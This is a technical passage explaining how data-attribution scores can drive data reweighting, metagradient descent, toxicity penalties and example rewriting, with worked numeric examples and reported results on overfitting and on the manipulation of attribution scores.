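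Choosing documents by their similarity to a reference collection is one of the simplest alternatives, but it did not beat random selection in studies of web text with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. A fair comparison should therefore include random selection and several methods that need little compute.

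## Using the scores as gradients in an objective

Selecting data by score makes one large change to the training data, but a score can also guide a series of small changes. If the score measures the rate at which validation loss falls as an example's data weight rises, one can do gradient descent on the data weights by repeatedly raising the weights of helpful examples a little and lowering those of harmful ones.

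### The two-level problem

The aim is to find data weights w such that the model trained with them has the lowest validation loss:

minimise V(θ*(w)) over w ≥ 0, where θ*(w) is the θ that minimises Σ w_i ℓ_i(θ)

The inner level trains the model and the outer level adjusts the weights. One outer step of size α is

new w_i = w_i + α × (score of i)

where the score is −dV/dw_i, so a helpful example gains weight.

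In the three-example model, keep the weight of C at 1 and give A and B a common weight a. The estimate is then θ = 3/(1 + 2a):

| Weight of A and of B | θ | Validation loss | Score of A (or B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.333 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.125 | −0.375 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.125 | 1.042 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |

At weights of 0.25 the estimate matches the validation point exactly. Deleting both zeros overshoots to θ = 3, where the loss is back at 0.5. The score changes sign along the way, so the gradient has to be recomputed as the weights change. Six outer steps with α = 0.5 and fresh scores bring the weights to about 0.264 and the loss to 0.0007. Reusing the first score of −1/3 for all six steps takes the weights to 0 and the loss back to 0.5.

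The solution isn't unique. Any weights for A and B that add up to half the weight of C give zero loss, so deleting A and halving B works just as well.

### Which scores are gradients of this problem

The influence function is the exact gradient if training has converged to a unique minimum with an invertible Hessian. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that extensions to large networks lose this guarantee. In practice, influence scores for a network track the proximal Bregman response function, which keeps the model's predictions near their current values. Using these scores as gradients over many outer steps may therefore lead away from the best data weights for a model trained from scratch.

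Unrolled scores, such as those from MAGIC, are gradients of the final loss of one fixed run. Using them changes the inner problem and therefore the best weights. In the two-step run, with C at weight 1, θ ends at 0.75 when A and B have full weight, 0.875 when each has weight 0.25, and 0.917 when both have weight 0. Deleting both A and B is now the best choice, because two steps are too few for θ to overshoot.

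A single-step score is the gradient of the loss after the next step only. More exactly, η × ∇V · ∇ℓ_i is the rate at which that loss falls as the example's weight in the step rises from zero, with all other weights also at zero. TracIn adds up such terms from different points in the run, but the total is not the gradient of the final loss. For C over two steps, TracIn gives 1.625 and the gradient is 0.833.

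A Shapley value averages over other datasets, so it isn't the gradient at the current one and can differ in sign from the influence score. For example, when the training set contains only A and C, A has a Shapley value of +0.1875 but an influence score of −0.375, so raising its weight would increase the loss.

Leave-one-out and Banzhaf values are gradients of a different objective, the multilinear extension. This objective is linear in each example's probability of being included, so it always has a maximum where every example is either fully included or fully excluded. In the three-example model, the best subset has a utility of 1.875, while training with fractional weights reaches 2.

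### Learned reweighting, one step at a time

Solving the two-level problem directly requires training a model to completion each time the weights change. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, avoided this by choosing new weights at every training step. They wanted to handle wrong labels and rare classes together. This is hard for methods that weight examples by their training loss, because mislabelled examples and examples of rare classes can both have high loss, but only the mislabelled ones should lose weight. They used a small, clean validation set to tell the two apart.

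Each training step then works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training examples and set their weights to zero.
2. Compute how the validation loss after the step would respond to each weight.
3. Set the weights of harmful examples to zero, and give each helpful example a weight in proportion to its score.
4. Rescale the weights to add up to 1, and update the model with them.

The quantity in the second step is the dot product of the training and validation gradients, as in TracIn. Ren and colleagues write it as the product of two smaller dot products, which is the identity that the ghost method uses. They estimate that the procedure takes about three times as long as ordinary training. They also prove that the validation loss never rises if the learning rate is small enough and each step uses the whole validation set.

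In the three-example model with a learning rate of 0.1, this rule gives C all the weight until θ passes 2, then splits the weight between A and B until θ falls below 2 again. The estimate ends up moving between 1.8 and 2.1, which is close to the target, but the procedure yields no fixed set of weights to reuse in another run.

Later versions keep a lasting weight for each example. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, analysed what happens to those weights over a long run. To first order, the weight of example i changes in proportion to

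(error on i) × Σ over validation examples j of [similarity of i and j] × (error on j)

where an error is the network's output minus the label, and similarity is the dot product of the output's gradients on the two examples. Under their assumptions, training goes through three phases. First, the weights of clean examples rise to 1 and those of mislabelled ones fall to 0. The weights then stay there while the validation error shrinks. Once it is close to zero, the whole expression is too, and approximation errors can outweigh it. Mislabelled examples may then regain weight.

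The proof assumes a very wide network, small learning rates and classes that the similarity measure separates cleanly. It shows that the filtering is no longer guaranteed to work in the last phase, though it still may. In an experiment with two classes of handwritten digits, the weights of mislabelled images drifted slowly and slightly away from zero late in training.

Zhang and colleagues replace the gradient dot product with the similarity of features from the network's second-to-last layer, counted as positive when the two examples' labels agree and negative when they differ. This removes the need to differentiate through an update. They report higher accuracy than other reweighting and selection methods on several benchmarks with noisy labels.

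### Metagradient descent

Engstrom and colleagues work with the gradient of the whole training run. They call any adjustable part of the training setup a metaparameter, and the derivative of the final loss with respect to it a metagradient. Metaparameters include data weights, the pixels of the training images and the learning rate at each step. The learning rate doesn't appear in the loss, so an influence function can't handle it.

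The team computes metagradients with REPLAY, the algorithm behind MAGIC. REPLAY divides the run into k segments, saves the state at the start of each, and recreates the states inside a segment when they are needed, dividing the segment again if necessary. For 1,024 steps and k = 32, it stores about 64 states and runs the training steps three times, in addition to the backward calculation.

Like MAGIC, metagradient descent needs smooth training. When Engstrom and colleagues differentiated through standard training procedures, the gradients were often infinite and generally didn't help improve the training setup.

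The smoothness of training can be tested with three runs: one on the original data, one with a small random change to the data, and one with twice that change. The test checks whether the second half of the change moved each parameter in the same direction as the first half, and gives more weight to parameters that moved further. The result lies between −1 and 1. For a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, smoothness improved with a wider network, with normalisation layers placed before the activation functions instead of after them, and with a scaled-down final output. These changes reduced accuracy only slightly, and metagradients were much more effective at improving the smoother setups.

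One data selection method lets each example appear in the training set zero or more times. The loss can't be differentiated with respect to a whole-number count, so the method computes how the final loss would respond to a tiny extra weight on each candidate at one chosen training step. It picks a random fraction of the candidates, adds a copy of each one predicted to lower the loss, and removes a copy of each one predicted to raise it. It then trains a new model on the updated dataset and repeats the process.

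On the small track of DataComp, a competition to select images and captions for training, the method improved on the previous leader by about as much as that leader had improved on random data. They also selected instructions for fine-tuning Gemma-2B and compared the results with those of LESS:

| Training data | Reasoning (BBH) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 35.2% | 41.2% |
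| Chosen by LESS | 35.2% | 41.8% |
| Chosen by metagradient descent | 36.7% | 42.5% |

The DataComp result is strong evidence that recomputed gradients can find much better training sets than one-off filters. The gains in fine-tuning are modest. Neither comparison includes the compute used for selection, and every outer step needs a full training run plus a backward pass through it. The method also optimized its selection for examples from the same tasks as the tests, which suits someone with a known target better than someone building a general model.

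Starting from a constant learning rate, the team used 50 metagradient steps to find a learning-rate schedule for CIFAR-10 as good as the best of more than 1,000 they tried in a grid search. They don't recommend the method for such small problems, because metagradient steps, unlike a grid search, can't run in parallel.

It is less clear whether data tuned on a smooth training procedure also works with an ordinary one. The best evidence comes from using metagradients to lower a model's accuracy. Changing 2.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images cut accuracy from 92% to 78% under the smooth procedure and from 92.8% to 82.6% under a standard one, so most of the effect carried over.

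### Penalising tokens that promote toxicity

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, put influence scores into the training objective itself, through the token penalty described earlier. For a text with selected tokens T, the loss becomes

−Σ over tokens not in T of log p(token) + λ × Σ over tokens in T of log p(token)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the token after the preceding text. With λ = 1, their choice, the selected tokens have a data weight of −1. Deletion would stop at 0. Ren and colleagues ruled out negative weights because minimising a negative loss is often unstable: the second sum can fall without limit as the probabilities approach zero.

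The experiments trained models on a billion tokens of web text for four epochs. For each test prompt, a model wrote 25 continuations, and a classifier checked whether any of them was toxic. The results for a model with a billion parameters were:

| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Accuracy at predicting a passage's last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.1% | 18.74 | 50.9% |
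| Removing texts with banned words | 44.8% | 18.48 | 49.8% |
| Removing texts the classifier calls toxic | 35.7% | 18.58 | 49.1% |
| DPO (fine-tuning on human preferences) | 43.3% | 19.14 | 54.4% |
| RAD (a second model steers the output) | 13.8% | not reported | 52.2% |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 22.22 | 46.4% |

Toxicity falls substantially, but so does fluency. Perplexity rose by 19% for this model and 29% for a Llama model of similar size, compared with 4% for the smallest model tested. Coalson and colleagues attribute the increases to the small training set and expect larger ones to help, but they did not test this. Applying the penalty during later fine-tuning worked almost as well and raised perplexity by at most 0.5%, so that looks like the better use of the method.

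The same classifier was used to select the toxic examples for computing influence scores and to evaluate the results. With this classifier, toxic continuations became nine times rarer. A different classifier, trained to detect subtler toxicity such as stereotyping, showed a drop from 56.3% to 23.0%, a factor of 2.4. Some of that difference reflects the harder task, but some of the ninefold reduction may be specific to the first classifier.

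The comparison also doesn't show how much the influence scores contributed. The filtering baselines removed text, while IF-Guide penalised it, and no baseline applied the same penalty to tokens chosen by a toxicity classifier. Matlin and colleagues point out that the method has yet to beat simple token classifiers once the compute for influence scores is included.

### Rewriting examples

Changing the weights of training examples can have less effect than changing their contents. In the three-example model, deleting A or doubling the weight of C moves θ from 1 to 1.5. Rewriting A from 0 to 3, with all the weights still at 1, moves θ to 2 and brings the loss to zero.

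Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared these kinds of change in language models. The behaviour they studied was abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used 300 such questions to compute EK-FAC influence scores for 64,000 fine-tuning examples. They then took the 1,600 examples with the highest scores, which should strengthen abstention, and the 1,600 with the lowest, which should weaken it. For each group they fine-tuned new models from the same starting point, with the data in the same order, after one of these changes:

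- deleting the examples
- doubling their weight
- replacing their answers with statements of being unable to answer
- replacing their answers with statements of willingness to comply

Influence scores are meant to predict the effects of deleting or doubling training examples. Yet across four models, deleting or doubling examples chosen by score had weak and inconsistent effects. These changes did no better than the same changes to random examples, and sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect. The results also showed no consistent pattern as the weight or number of examples varied.

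Rewriting had clear effects in both directions, and they grew with the number of examples rewritten. The table shows how often the models declined to answer unanswerable questions when the new answers encouraged abstention:

| Model | No change | 1,600 random examples rewritten | Highest scores rewritten | Lowest scores rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
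| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Rewriting adds 1,600 explicit examples of abstention, a much stronger signal than doubling the weight of existing answers, so a larger effect is expected. The random column controls for this, and it shows that rewriting had a larger effect when the examples were selected by influence score than when the same number were selected at random. On the smallest model, selecting by influence score also worked better than selecting by TRAK or plain gradient dot products.

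These results support using influence scores to identify which examples affect a behaviour, but they are evidence against treating the scores as gradients for changes of this size. The scores estimate the effect of a tiny reweighting of examples around a finished model, whereas the experiment doubled or removed examples' weights and fine-tuned again from the start. The scores also measured effects on the probability of particular written refusals, which is only a proxy for how often a model abstains.

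Rewriting had side effects. For OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77% to 71% after rewriting the highest-scoring examples and to 68% after rewriting the lowest-scoring. When Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, rewriting the highest-scoring examples raised the score on one safety test from 0.79 to 0.88. It also lowered the score on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals of harmless requests, from 0.52 to 0.25.

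### When the score becomes the target

An optimiser that follows a score also fits the score's errors. Some of these errors come from the validation set. Suppose that, in the three-example model, new data averages 1 and the validation point of 2 is high by chance. Equal weights then give the best estimate, θ = 1. Tuning the weights reduces the validation loss to zero but raises the expected loss on new data by 0.5.

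Engstrom and colleagues could overfit far more easily when they selected fine-tuning data, because they adjusted 270,679 counts to suit a handful of target examples. They saw signs of overfitting as they took more steps. To limit it, they computed metagradients on some of the available examples and used others to choose the step size and the number of steps.

Adjusting fewer quantities also helps. Zhang and colleagues describe a method from Shu and colleagues (2019) that learns one smooth function to turn an example's loss into its weight, instead of learning a separate weight for every example. For language models, Matlin and colleagues recommend testing on task formats not used in the attribution and setting limits in advance on any loss of safety, fluency or related abilities.

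Scores also go out of date, because an influence score depends on the gradients and curvature at one checkpoint. Luo and colleagues warn that even the sizes of scores from different checkpoints are not comparable. Metagradient descent deals with this by training a new model before each change, which is impractical for a large pretraining run. Matlin and colleagues suggest testing a proposed change in a short trial first, for example near the end of training.

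However, a ranking can remain useful even when the exact scores no longer apply. Luo and colleagues used the ranking from OLMo2-1B to choose which examples to rewrite for the other three models, and this still generally worked much better than rewriting random examples.

If scores determine payments, contributors have a reason to raise their scores. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, studied a scheme that pays for the highest-scoring training examples. In tests with images and text, subtle changes to the data multiplied a contributor's share by between 1.85 and 6.43. The scheme is vulnerable partly because many attribution methods give high scores to unusual examples, whether or not they are useful.

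*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem when several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. One participant could raise its measured contribution without changing the model's accuracy, and most of the honest participants' shares fell. Monitoring accuracy would therefore miss the manipulation, and existing checks for abnormal updates also missed it. Gao and colleagues call for scoring rules that resist such manipulation and give participants no reason to attempt it.
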